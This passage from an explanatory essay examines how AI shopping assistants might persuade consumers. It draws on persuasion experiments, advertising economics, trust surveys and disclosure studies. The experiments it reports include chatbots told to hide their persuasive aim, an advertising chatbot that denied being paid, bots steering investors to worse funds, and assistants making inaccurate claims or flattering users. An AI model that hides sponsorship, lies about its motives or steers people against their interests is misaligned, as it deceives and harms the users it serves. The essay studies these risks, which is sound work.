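Shorter replies made no clear difference to beliefs about conspiracies but eliminated the AI's lead over the debaters, which may be because the reductions differed in size. Costello and colleagues halved the words but reduced the number of claims only from about 26 to 18, while the limits in the debating experiment reduced it from 37 to 12 and lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points. If every halving of the claims lowers the effect by the same amount, that is about 2.6 points per halving. Going from 26 claims to 18 would then lower it by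 about 1.5 points, which the conspiracy experiment was far too small to detect. This is only a rough check, because the two experiments used different topics and scales.

The relevance of the facts may also have made up for there being fewer of them. The conspiracy believers had already explained their reasons, so the AI could respond with facts that addressed those reasons. The political experiments of 2025 count somewhat against this explanation, since giving the model people's reasons in advance added little. But those models could supply any number of facts, so selecting the most relevant ones was less important. None of these experiments compared an assistant that had information about a shopper's needs with one that didn't, which would be one of the most useful tests for purchases.

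### When chatbots did no better than campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no advantage for AI in two political experiments with 10,417 people. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. In the other experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds, and did slightly worse on one of the two measures.

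These chatbots behaved very differently from the AI that beat the debaters. Chen and colleagues told theirs to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters wrote about 300 in every reply. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling an AI to use a similar strategy, drawing out people's views before arguing, made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

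So the chatbots may have done no better than the videos because they used too few facts. Other explanations are possible. The models were older, and the researchers had chosen the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of changing one voter's mind, including the cost of getting people's attention. They put it at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. But they thought campaigns would struggle to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot.

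### From opinions to purchases

A shopping assistant mostly avoids that problem, because Ana started the conversation and will keep reading until she has an answer. She probably also knows less about washing machines than most voters know about immigration. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

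*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI conversations increased the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the approaches increased it the most, by 23.7 points.

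An increase of 16.2 points is still large, so information clearly didn't stop people from acting. But the results make it risky to assume that facts change what people buy just because they change their opinions.

How much this matters probably depends on the purchase. Ana has already decided to buy a washing machine, so facts that change her view of which is best will probably change what she buys. Someone whose old machine still works is more like the person deciding whether to sign a petition, and a seller may gain more by getting them to plan when and how they will order a new one. Facts therefore probably matter more when people choose between products than when they decide whether to buy anything at all, the decision that worried Galbraith more.

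Choosing between products also differs from judging a conspiracy theory because there are good arguments on both sides. The AI that argued against conspiracy theories could be both persuasive and accurate because most of the evidence was against them. But an assistant could make a strong factual case for either of two decent washing machines.

### Is this informative advertising?

If an assistant persuades mainly through relevant facts, its influence looks a lot like the informative advertising that economists such as Stigler welcomed. Ana needs to know how loud the machine is, and the assistant saves her an evening of searching. The conspiracy experiment supports this favourable view, since an AI told only to inform changed beliefs about as much as one trying to persuade.

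This defence depends on the facts being true. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their political conversations, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy fell when models were told to use more facts, from 78% to 62% for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o. In an average conversation, the persuading AI made about 6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conversations, it made 22, of which 30% (roughly six or seven) were inaccurate.

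When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Falsehood therefore doesn't seem to be what made the models persuasive, and a seller may have little to gain from having an assistant lie.

Making inaccurate claims may not make an AI much less persuasive, though. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Some of the newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the accuracy of what people were told depended heavily on which AI they talked to.

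Buyers can discover some errors themselves. Ana will hear how loud the machine is the first time she uses it, but she may never learn whether the assistant was right about the bearing in her sister's machine.

True facts can also mislead if the assistant selects them. Suppose Ana is comparing machines A and B, and the better machine generally wins on 60% of features. At first she thinks each is equally likely to be better. If she hears about n features on which A wins, and takes them for a fair sample, her odds that A is better become

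(0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ.

After five such facts, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, so she is 88% sure. After ten, the odds are about 58 to 1, and she is 98% sure. But if the machines have 25 features, even the worse one wins on about ten. An assistant could find ten true points in favour of whichever machine it wanted to sell, so those ten points should hardly change her mind. The more facts an assistant can find, the more easily it can build a one-sided case without saying anything false.

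Stigler also argued that information helps buyers find better alternatives. Ana can learn thirty-seven facts about machine A and still know little about whether she should buy machine B.

Ana can protect herself in one way that she couldn't with an advertisement, by asking where machine B is better. An assistant that doesn't lie would then have to tell her or avoid the question. But she has to think to ask, and the more complete the first answer seems, the less reason she has to.

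## What changes when the same assistant advises a person for months?

Ana may buy a washing machine once in ten years and coffee every fortnight, and she can ask the same assistant about both. Single-session experiments can't show whether the assistant's influence grows as the advice continues or shrinks as she gets used to it. Advertisers have faced a similar question for decades, since they rarely expect one advertisement to be enough to persuade a buyer.

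### How repeated advertising builds up and wears out

Some of an advertisement's effect arrives later, which economists call carry-over. Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow modelled it as a stock of goodwill that advertising builds and forgetting wears away. *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (2018) gives their equation as

dA/dt = q u(t) − δA(t)

where A is goodwill, u is the rate of spending, q is how effective the advertising is, and δ is how fast people forget. If spending stays constant, goodwill levels off at qu/δ, the point where people forget as much each week as the new advertising adds. The television study by Shapiro and colleagues assumed that 10% fades each week, so a brand that stopped advertising would lose half its goodwill in about seven weeks.

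Estimates of advertising's carry-over into later sales vary a lot. *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020) found more carry-over in search advertising than earlier research had found in newspapers, radio and television, though a previous study of a clothing retailer had found almost none. The 2020 estimate is based on how well past sales predict current ones, so it may include some purchases by customers who came back simply because they liked what they had bought.

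Repetition can also wear an advertisement out. Research reviewed in *A gradual approach for maximising user conversion without compromising experience* (2019) found that people recognise a brand better after seeing its banner repeatedly, but click less after the first exposure and less again after the third. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (2019), however, cites a laboratory experiment in which high-quality advertisements didn't wear out.

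An assistant is probably less affected by wear-out than advertising is, and depends less on carry-over. It can recommend the same coffee to Ana in January because the price has dropped and in March because her sister is visiting, so Ana doesn't hear the same message twice. She also doesn't have to remember January's advice at the shop, because she asks again each time she buys.

Short experiments can give badly wrong estimates of long-run effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of lessons from technology companies, describes a test in which the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements its listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

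### What buyers learn from using a product

Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, distinguished search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay, from experience qualities, which they can't. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. If a seller exaggerates the style of the dress, shoppers notice when they see it, and the seller loses credibility. Their main power over a seller who exaggerates the taste of the tuna is to refuse to buy it again.

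In Nelson's account, when products have experience qualities, which people can judge only through use, buyers try a fixed number of brands and then stay with the best. Suppose Ana would score different coffees anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If she picks one at random and sticks with it, it will score 50 on average. Keeping the better of two raises the average to 67, and keeping the best of four raises it to 80. Each purchase also tests the product, so repeated buying can correct an advertiser's influence without anyone arguing against it. According to a report from the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, personal experience works best for cheap, frequently bought products with no hidden health or safety risks.

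But the improvement from 50 to 80 comes entirely from comparing coffees. If the assistant recommends the same one every fortnight, Ana learns exactly how good that coffee is and nothing about the others. A coffee that scores 70 tastes fine, and she can't tell from drinking it that she would have given another one 85. Experience therefore protects her well against bad products, because disappointment makes her look elsewhere, but much less against decent products that are slightly wrong for her.

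Relying on the assistant could still be sensible. If it could predict Ana's taste well enough to pick the best of ten coffees, she would average 91 without drinking any bad ones. If it was working for her, her feedback would improve its advice. An assistant promoting certain brands could use the same feedback to find the sponsored coffee she is least likely to complain about.

### An illustration of how a small tilt adds up

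Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Ana asks her assistant about 20 kinds of household product and buys each kind ten times a year. For 16 of them, the assistant recommends whatever suits her best. For the other four, it recommends a sponsored product that is worth £1 less to her. She loses £40 a year, or less than £1 a week, and would hardly notice. If a million households each lost that much, the total would be £40 million a year.

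Now suppose that each time Ana uses one of the four sponsored products, there is a chance p that she realises something else would be better and switches for good. On average, she buys each sponsored product

(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) / p

times in the first year instead of ten.

| Chance of switching after each use | Loss in the first year | Loss in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £40 | £40 |
| 5% | £32 | £19 |
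| 25% | £15 | £1 |

If Ana learns quickly, experience removes nearly all the harm by the second year. If she never sees the alternatives, her chance of switching may be close to zero, and the loss continues for as long as she follows the advice. The assistant could also replace each sponsored product she rejects with another, which would undo some of what she had learned.

If the assistant steers a person once, towards a mattress worth £40 less to her than the one she would otherwise have bought, she loses as much as she would from a year of slightly worse groceries. Experience doesn't help her, because she won't buy another mattress for a decade.

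### Memory, habit and attachment

Over months, an assistant can also build up a record of Ana's life, and she may get into the habit of asking it or become attached to it. In the trials so far, repeated use has mattered more than stored memory, though memory is the most obvious of these changes.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots received summaries of the earlier conversations, some received the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the person. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Five days may also be too short for stored memory to become very useful.

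A longer trial also found little effect from memory. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. People easily noticed whether their version remembered them, but memory mostly made no difference to how much they liked it or how attached they became.

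Warmth made more difference, and its effects changed over the month. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Their sadness at ending the conversations grew, however, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For 45%, both rose, as they might with any good product. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful.

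These results suggest that people may keep returning to an assistant after they've come to enjoy it less, which would weaken the check Nelson described. They don't show that people would also keep buying what it recommended.

Evidence from other trials is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which, over three weeks, people became less drawn to a chatbot and told it less about themselves. In another study, which lasted five weeks, people became more attached but not more dependent.

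### Asking the assistant instead of friends

Hayek expected other consumers to correct a producer's influence, so it matters whether people who use an assistant for months ask their friends for advice less often. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

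By the end of the study, people with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral AI. This happened even though the flattering AI didn't remember earlier conversations. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives but spent no less time with other people, so they could still see what their friends were buying, even if they were less inclined to ask them for advice.

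The topic of conversation also seems to matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. These are stated preferences, and the researchers excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly for incomplete participation.

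Conversations about coffee are presumably closer to the non-personal kind, so shopping advice alone may not create much attachment. But the assistant that recommends Ana's coffee may have discussed her marriage with her the evening before, an advantage that a shop assistant rarely has.

### A record of good advice

Months of use also give Ana a record to judge the assistant by. If its recipes have worked a hundred times, she has good evidence that it knows about cooking, but she may also give its advice more weight when she chooses a mortgage.

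Whether months of good advice should make a person trust an assistant more depends on what could go wrong. Suppose she starts out thinking the assistant is equally likely to be impartial or to steer her whenever a provider stands to earn a large commission. Both kinds of assistant would give her the same recipes, because recipes earn no commission. After a hundred good recipes, she should still think the two equally likely. Only advice on which the two would differ can help her tell them apart. Similarly, the credit rating agencies' long record didn't protect investors once the agencies' incentives had changed.

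However, a long relationship gives the provider a stronger reason to be honest than most advertisers have, at least about things Ana is likely to discover. The provider wants her to return, and if she caught one dishonest recommendation, she could start to doubt all the others.

None of these trials tested whether good advice on small matters makes people follow bad advice on large ones. It seems likely, since people judge human advisers in much the same way.

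### How long persuasion lasts

The best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from the contest between AI and human persuaders about British politics and charity. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same political issues again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

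About 14% of the AI's effect therefore remained, which is surprising for a 14-minute conversation. But when people who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on their donations.

This kind of fading protects a voter more than a shopper, because a voter may have months to hear the other side before an election, while Ana may buy the coffee before the conversation ends. If she asks again two weeks later, the assistant can renew its influence before much of it has faded.

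Nobody knows whether repeated conversations keep adding to the effect. Suppose the political effect faded steadily over ten months, by about 17% a month. If a new conversation each month had the full original effect, the goodwill model would predict an eventual total shift of about 74 points out of 100. That is hard to believe, so later conversations probably add less, or most of the fading happens soon after the first one.

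Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) already provides records of 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations with an AI model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same model and topic throughout, so researchers can study how opinions changed from week to week. Because all 770 people talked to an AI, it will be harder to tell how their opinions would have changed without one.

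### Signs of distorted judgement in real conversations

Trials can miss what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and two colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, lead to value judgements that weren't really the person's own, or produce actions at odds with the person's values. They called the risk severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many parts of life. They also looked for signs that any of this had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

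| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Milder cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

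These rates are low, but they are per conversation, and the researchers couldn't follow individual users from one conversation to the next. Suppose everyone has 1,000 conversations a year. If severe distortion of beliefs were equally likely in all of them, about half of users would encounter it at least once that year. If it were confined to 1% of users, each of them would encounter it 76 times. The second possibility is probably closer to the truth, since vulnerable users had higher rates, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

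The finding on value judgements is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers could recognise a distorted judgement only if the user showed some awareness of it in the same conversation. Someone whose taste in coffee had slowly moved towards a sponsored brand would see nothing to regret and wouldn't mention the change.

Users' ratings don't help much in identifying distortion either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. Such conversations became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were giving feedback.

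### Following purchases over months

No published study seems to have followed what people buy, or what they come to like, through months of advice from one assistant. The claim that commercial steering grows stronger with time is therefore an inference from trials about feelings, personal advice and politics.

Among purchasing studies, the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question, but its exit survey took place in the same session as the book choice. Readers whose assistant had promoted certain books gave almost the same average rating, about 4.2 out of 5, as readers whose assistant had stayed neutral. Nobody had yet read the book they chose, so they couldn't have learned from experience.

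A more useful trial could give several hundred households a grocery assistant for six months, with half of the assistants slightly favouring certain brands. At the end, everyone could blind-taste a favoured coffee and a rival the assistant had never mentioned. If people in the steered households preferred the rival but were still buying the favoured brand, experience would have failed to correct the assistant's influence. If they had already switched to the rival, experience would have corrected it. The result would be hardest to interpret if they had come to prefer the favoured coffee while the other households still preferred the rival.

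## Does trust in an assistant disarm the caution people show towards sellers?

Ana knows who pays for a coffee advertisement and can allow for that. The same praise for the coffee may affect her differently when it comes from an assistant that has helped her for months with recipes and her son's eczema. Economists who tolerate advertising do so partly because they expect buyers to be wary of it, so it matters whether people are equally wary of an assistant.

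### How people discount a seller's message

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it, which they called persuasion knowledge. They proposed that people use a sales attempt to judge the seller as well as the product.

Suppose Ana reads on a website that only two packets of coffee remain at this price. She may first take this as information about stock. Once she recognises it as a way of hurrying her, she learns more about the seller and gives the claim less weight. She may still buy the coffee, because she can allow for the seller's motive without rejecting everything the seller claims.

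If buyers do this reliably, advertisers can exaggerate without doing much harm, and officials don't have to decide which exaggerations to ban. But people first have to suspect a motive. According to the lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people suspect one depends on how easily it comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

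The motive behind most advertisements is obvious, because they interrupt a programme or fill a billboard and everyone knows that a company paid for them. Ana starts a conversation with an assistant because she wants help choosing a washing machine. She is busy comparing spin speeds, and advice on which machine to buy reads much like advice on removing a stain. If a manufacturer has paid for the recommendation, little in the conversation will remind her that this is possible. But suspicion could also make her ignore good advice that nobody paid for.

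### Advisers who earn commission

People already face this combination of trust and hidden payment when they consult human advisers, such as mortgage brokers. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, by Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani (2012), models a market in which an adviser can make an effort to learn which product suits a customer, and the sellers can pay the adviser a commission on each sale.

The effect of the commission depends on what customers believe. Wary customers know the adviser has an interest in the sale, and they will pay less if they expect biased advice, so companies gain little from biasing it. A commission can even help by rewarding the adviser for learning what the customer needs. Naive customers believe the advice is impartial, so companies can charge them more and use the extra money to pay higher commissions. Inderst and Ottaviani concluded that mandatory disclosure could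 protect naive customers, but that banning commissions could leave advisers with too little reason to find out what suits each customer.

The argument against a ban seems weaker for assistants. An assistant can compare fifty washing machines for Ana at very little extra cost, so the comparison is worthwhile without a commission.

Some human advisers exploit their customers' trust. Greubel and colleagues cite research on insurance agents who recommended strictly inferior products because they earned commission, and on brokers who sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. They also cite evidence that some advisers put their own money into the costly products they recommend. These advisers presumably believe their own advice, so looking for signs of insincerity wouldn't protect their customers.

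### How far people trust assistants

Surveys give very different impressions of how much people trust AI's advice on products. In April 2026, only 23% of American shoppers named AI assistants as a trusted source of shopping recommendations, which put assistants last among the sources, according to EMARKETER's *Shoppers ask AI for help but don't trust its advice*. But the advertising trade body IAB found that people who shop with AI rank it as their second most influential source, behind search engines and ahead of friends and family, according to TV Technology's *Survey*.

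Much of the disagreement between surveys probably comes from differences in the questions they asked. The table below compares four surveys. EMARKETER's *Trust in AI recommendations gives challenger brands a new path to credibility* reports Boston Consulting Group's figures, PPC Land reports those of the advertising company RTB House, and Chain Store Age reports those of the marketing agency Fractl. The fourth survey is from Bizrate Insights (2026).

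| Survey | What it measured | AI | Friends and family | Experts or reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, worldwide | Trust the source "completely" | 20% | 19% | 20% (experts) |
| RTB House, United States | Trust the source | 44% (leading AI tool) | 59% | Not available |
| Fractl | Trust the source most for product recommendations | 14% | 11% | 11% (review sites) |
| Bizrate Insights | Trust the source for online purchases | 15% (AI summaries of reviews) | 54% | 71% (customer reviews) |

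Friends did badly in Fractl's survey, where people had to pick the one source they trusted most and 39% picked Google's search results. People may have picked a source that covers every kind of product, even if they would sooner believe a friend who owns the product they are considering. In the RTB House and Bizrate surveys, where people could say they trusted several sources, friends came out well ahead of AI. Boston Consulting Group counted only complete trust, which few people had in any of these sources, and found AI and friends about level.

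Assistants fare better against sources that people associate with advertising. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. In that survey, 56% trusted AI tools, 47% trusted television and radio, and 29% trusted social media influencers, who often earn money by promoting products. In the older British survey that Driver cites, only 20% trusted the advertising industry. Assistants may therefore rank between friends and advertisements, but these figures come from different groups answering different questions.

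Frequent users of AI seem to trust it more than users overall. UKTN's *Consumer group warns against trusting AI financial advice* (2025) reports that around half of British AI users trusted its information to a great or reasonable extent, rising to two thirds among frequent users. This doesn't show that use builds trust, since people who trust AI are presumably more willing to use it.

Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. Only 14% of people who use AI trust its recommendations enough to buy without checking, according to EMARKETER's *AI product recommendations still require trust-building across channels*. But in Zac and Gal's experiment, people reported trusting assistants less than search and still spent more when they used an assistant.

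Whether people use their persuasion knowledge depends mainly on whether they suspect that a recommendation serves somebody else, and many don't seem to suspect this. In a survey reported by RetailWire, about 48% of American shoppers didn't know that companies often pay agencies to influence AI results. In RTB House's American sample, 42% agreed that AI provides trusted, unbiased information.

Other people would accept some bias. ASD's *AI Shopping's Two-Tier Future* reports that in a PSE Consulting survey of 4,250 people in four countries, 43% would use a free assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations, while only 27% would pay for an impartial one.

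### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

If people trust an assistant because they don't suspect a motive, telling them about the motive should make them more careful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with political opinions. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued in favour, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade people using facts and evidence without revealing its aim.

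Everyone learned that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers varied only the notices that people saw:

- **No notice.** The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- **AI notice.** People saw a card for at least ten seconds, with the European Union's badge for AI-generated content and an explanation that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation.
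- **AI and intent notice.** People also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had instructions to hide its aim. The card reproduced the chatbot's instructions, and the banner repeated that it was there to change their opinion.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and 13.1 points in the group with the AI notice. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the notice's effect at almost exactly zero and ruled out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. In the group that also learned about the chatbot's aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

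The AI notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group identified their conversation partner as a chatbot, and 29.5% of the control group remembered an AI label they had never seen. Of the people shown the notice, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. These results cast doubt on what the European Union's AI Act can achieve with its requirement, which has applied since 2 August 2026, that providers inform people they are interacting with an AI.

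The fuller notice had much the effect expected from Friestad and Wright's model. People who saw it were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, and argued back more in their heads, than people who saw only the AI notice. They also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but weren't clearly angrier. They didn't simply leave early, and wrote slightly more messages than the control group. But they judged the campaign more harshly, which could give a company a reason to keep its notices vague.

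The fuller notice combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The chatbot's instruction to hide its aim may have been especially damaging, since people have good reason to distrust anyone told to conceal a motive. The researchers also chose policies on which AI had previously been persuasive. People might pay less attention to such a notice if they saw it every day. Some of the reduction could also come from underreporting, since someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their mind may not want to admit that it succeeded.

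### A small "Sponsored" link

Commercial notices are often much less direct. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inserted advertisements into its answers. It inferred people's interests from what they typed, then picked a product at random from ten that fitted the topic. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), by Tang and Shin, gives the example of a request for a diet and exercise plan, which the chatbot answered partly by recommending a particular calorie-counting app.

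The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. One group used a chatbot without advertisements, another saw unlabelled advertisements, and a third saw a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement.

About half the labelled group didn't notice the link, and hardly anyone clicked it. Most people who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers seem more credible.

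Half the participants in each group used GPT-4o, the stronger of the study's two models. They rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without any. Labelling the advertisements lowered these ratings, but they were still higher than for the version without advertisements. Once asked about advertising, many participants described it as manipulative or intrusive.

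About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or tried to make it stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied taking money to advertise. People can use a conversation to investigate a persuader's motives, which they can't do with an advertisement, but a false answer could leave them less suspicious than if they had never asked.

Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot, so their study doesn't show that people bought anything because of it. With two models and three kinds of chatbot, each combination had only about 30 participants. The chatbot advertised about eight times in an average conversation. People might find occasional advertisements less annoying but also be less likely to recognise them.

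### Why did other warnings make so little difference?

In the eBook experiment, readers in the disclosure condition could miss the labels, but they also received a warning before they started. Of these readers, 55.5% still chose a sponsored title, compared with 61.2% without the warning. In the fund experiment, the bank's chatbot influenced investors as much as the neutral one did, even though they knew about the bank's bonus. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found that disclosing the aim to persuade did not clearly weaken the effect of conversations about conspiracy theories.

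The conspiracy result may not conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. Halving the effect of the original conversation would have made a difference of about 5.5 points, slightly too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

The conflict with the eBook result is harder to dismiss. Without a warning, readers chose sponsored titles about 41 percentage points more often than chance would predict. Halving that influence would have reduced the share by about 20 points, but the data are compatible with a reduction of at most about 15. The fund experiment gives no sign of a reduction either, since the bank's chatbot had slightly more influence than the neutral one.

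Differences in wording may explain some of this. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed which titles were sponsored without realising that the assistant's arguments were part of the promotion. The debriefing supports this explanation. It put off about as many readers in the group with labels as in the other persuasion groups, so readers probably learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels. The assistants also sometimes presented sponsorship as evidence of a book's quality or relevance.

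Investors in the fund experiment learned that a bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. This gave them a reason to doubt the advice, but they didn't know which way to correct for it. Checking the arithmetic would have helped, but the stakes were small.

Human advisers under the same kind of notice had less influence than the chatbot. People may be quicker to correct for another person's interests, but the chatbot may also have argued better. Greubel and colleagues had an AI model rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the ratings accounted for a considerable share, but not all, of the difference. Every human adviser had a financial interest, so the experiment can't show how much the notice reduced their influence.

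Timing explains less. Both the eBook readers and the participants in the political experiment received a warning before the conversation and reminders during it.

The kind of decision may matter more. Someone who distrusts a political chatbot can keep the opinion they already had, but a reader choosing between unfamiliar novels may have no earlier preference and still has to pick one. Most of what the reader knows about those novels comes from the assistant, so distrusting it doesn't give them another way to choose.

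It also matters whether the persuader's claims are sound. A hidden motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. This could help explain why openness did little to weaken the AI's arguments against conspiracy theories, since the AI had plenty of good evidence against them. It doesn't explain the fund experiment, where knowing about the bonus didn't help people even when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

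Researchers could separate the effect of wording from the effect of the decision by repeating the eBook experiment with a notice like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. The notice would tell readers that the assistant had instructions to talk them into sponsored titles, and would show them those instructions. If far fewer then chose a sponsored title, clearer wording could make shoppers more careful too. If most still chose one, they might need a second source of advice more than a better warning.

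### Warranted and misplaced trust

Greater caution isn't always an improvement, because an assistant may be giving good advice. In the fund experiment, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider without advice. With the neutral chatbot, the figure was 87.2% when it promoted the better provider and 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. If q is the share of cases in which the chatbot promotes the better provider, consulting it improves choices on average when

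87.2q + 34.4(1 − q) > 63.7.

This is true when q is above about 0.55. If the chatbot promoted the better provider nine times in ten, about 82% of investors would choose well, and a warning that made them ignore the chatbot would harm them. In the experiment, chance decided which provider the chatbot promoted, so the investors' trust was misplaced.

Trust in an assistant's ability can be justified even when trust in its aims is not. The model behind the chatbot could nearly always identify the better provider when nobody told it which one to promote. Investors who thought it understood the fees were right, but they mistakenly assumed it would recommend the provider it could identify as better.

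People seem more alert to errors than to conflicts of interest. In the FCA survey, 73% knew that AI can provide inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it cites. Such checks can catch mistakes like one Gemini made when the British consumer group Which? tested several AI tools in 2025. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder after a bad job, which could have put the customer in breach of contract. But checking the sources won't necessarily reveal that an assistant has left out a better product.

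Some of the trust may also come from a belief in protections that don't exist. In the same FCA survey, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation through official schemes if the advice went wrong. People often have these protections when they consult a regulated human adviser, but not when they use a general-purpose chatbot.

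## If an assistant changes what a person wants, which wants measure the gain?

Suppose nobody misleads Ana about who pays her assistant, and after months of its recommendations she really loves the coffee it favours. A bag costs £8. Before the recommendations, she would have paid at most £6 for one, and now she would pay up to £9. Each bag therefore leaves her £1 better off judged by what she wants now, but £2 worse off judged by what she wanted before.

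Economists usually avoid this problem by taking wants as given. If Ana's wants stay fixed while she shops, buying the coffee shows that it is worth at least its £8 price to her, and any value above that is her gain. But this reasoning fails if the advice that led her to buy the coffee also changed how much she wanted it. Her gain could then be measured using the £6 the coffee was worth to her before the advice or the £9 it was worth to her afterwards, and her purchase can't show which is right.

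The problem doesn't arise for every purchase. Ana wanted a quiet, reliable washing machine before she asked for advice, and she still does. The assistant changed only her beliefs about particular machines, which somebody could check. The gain measured by her old wants differs from the gain measured by her new ones when an assistant changes her tastes or makes her want something she had never thought of buying. These changes are closer to what worried Galbraith.

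### Judging both outcomes by the same wants

*Advertising and Welfare* (Dixit and Norman, 1978) considers people's wants both before and after advertising, but doesn't mix the two. *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Goddard, 1996) explains why. Advertising that changes what people want also changes the demand curve, so comparing the old curve with the new one can't measure a gain.

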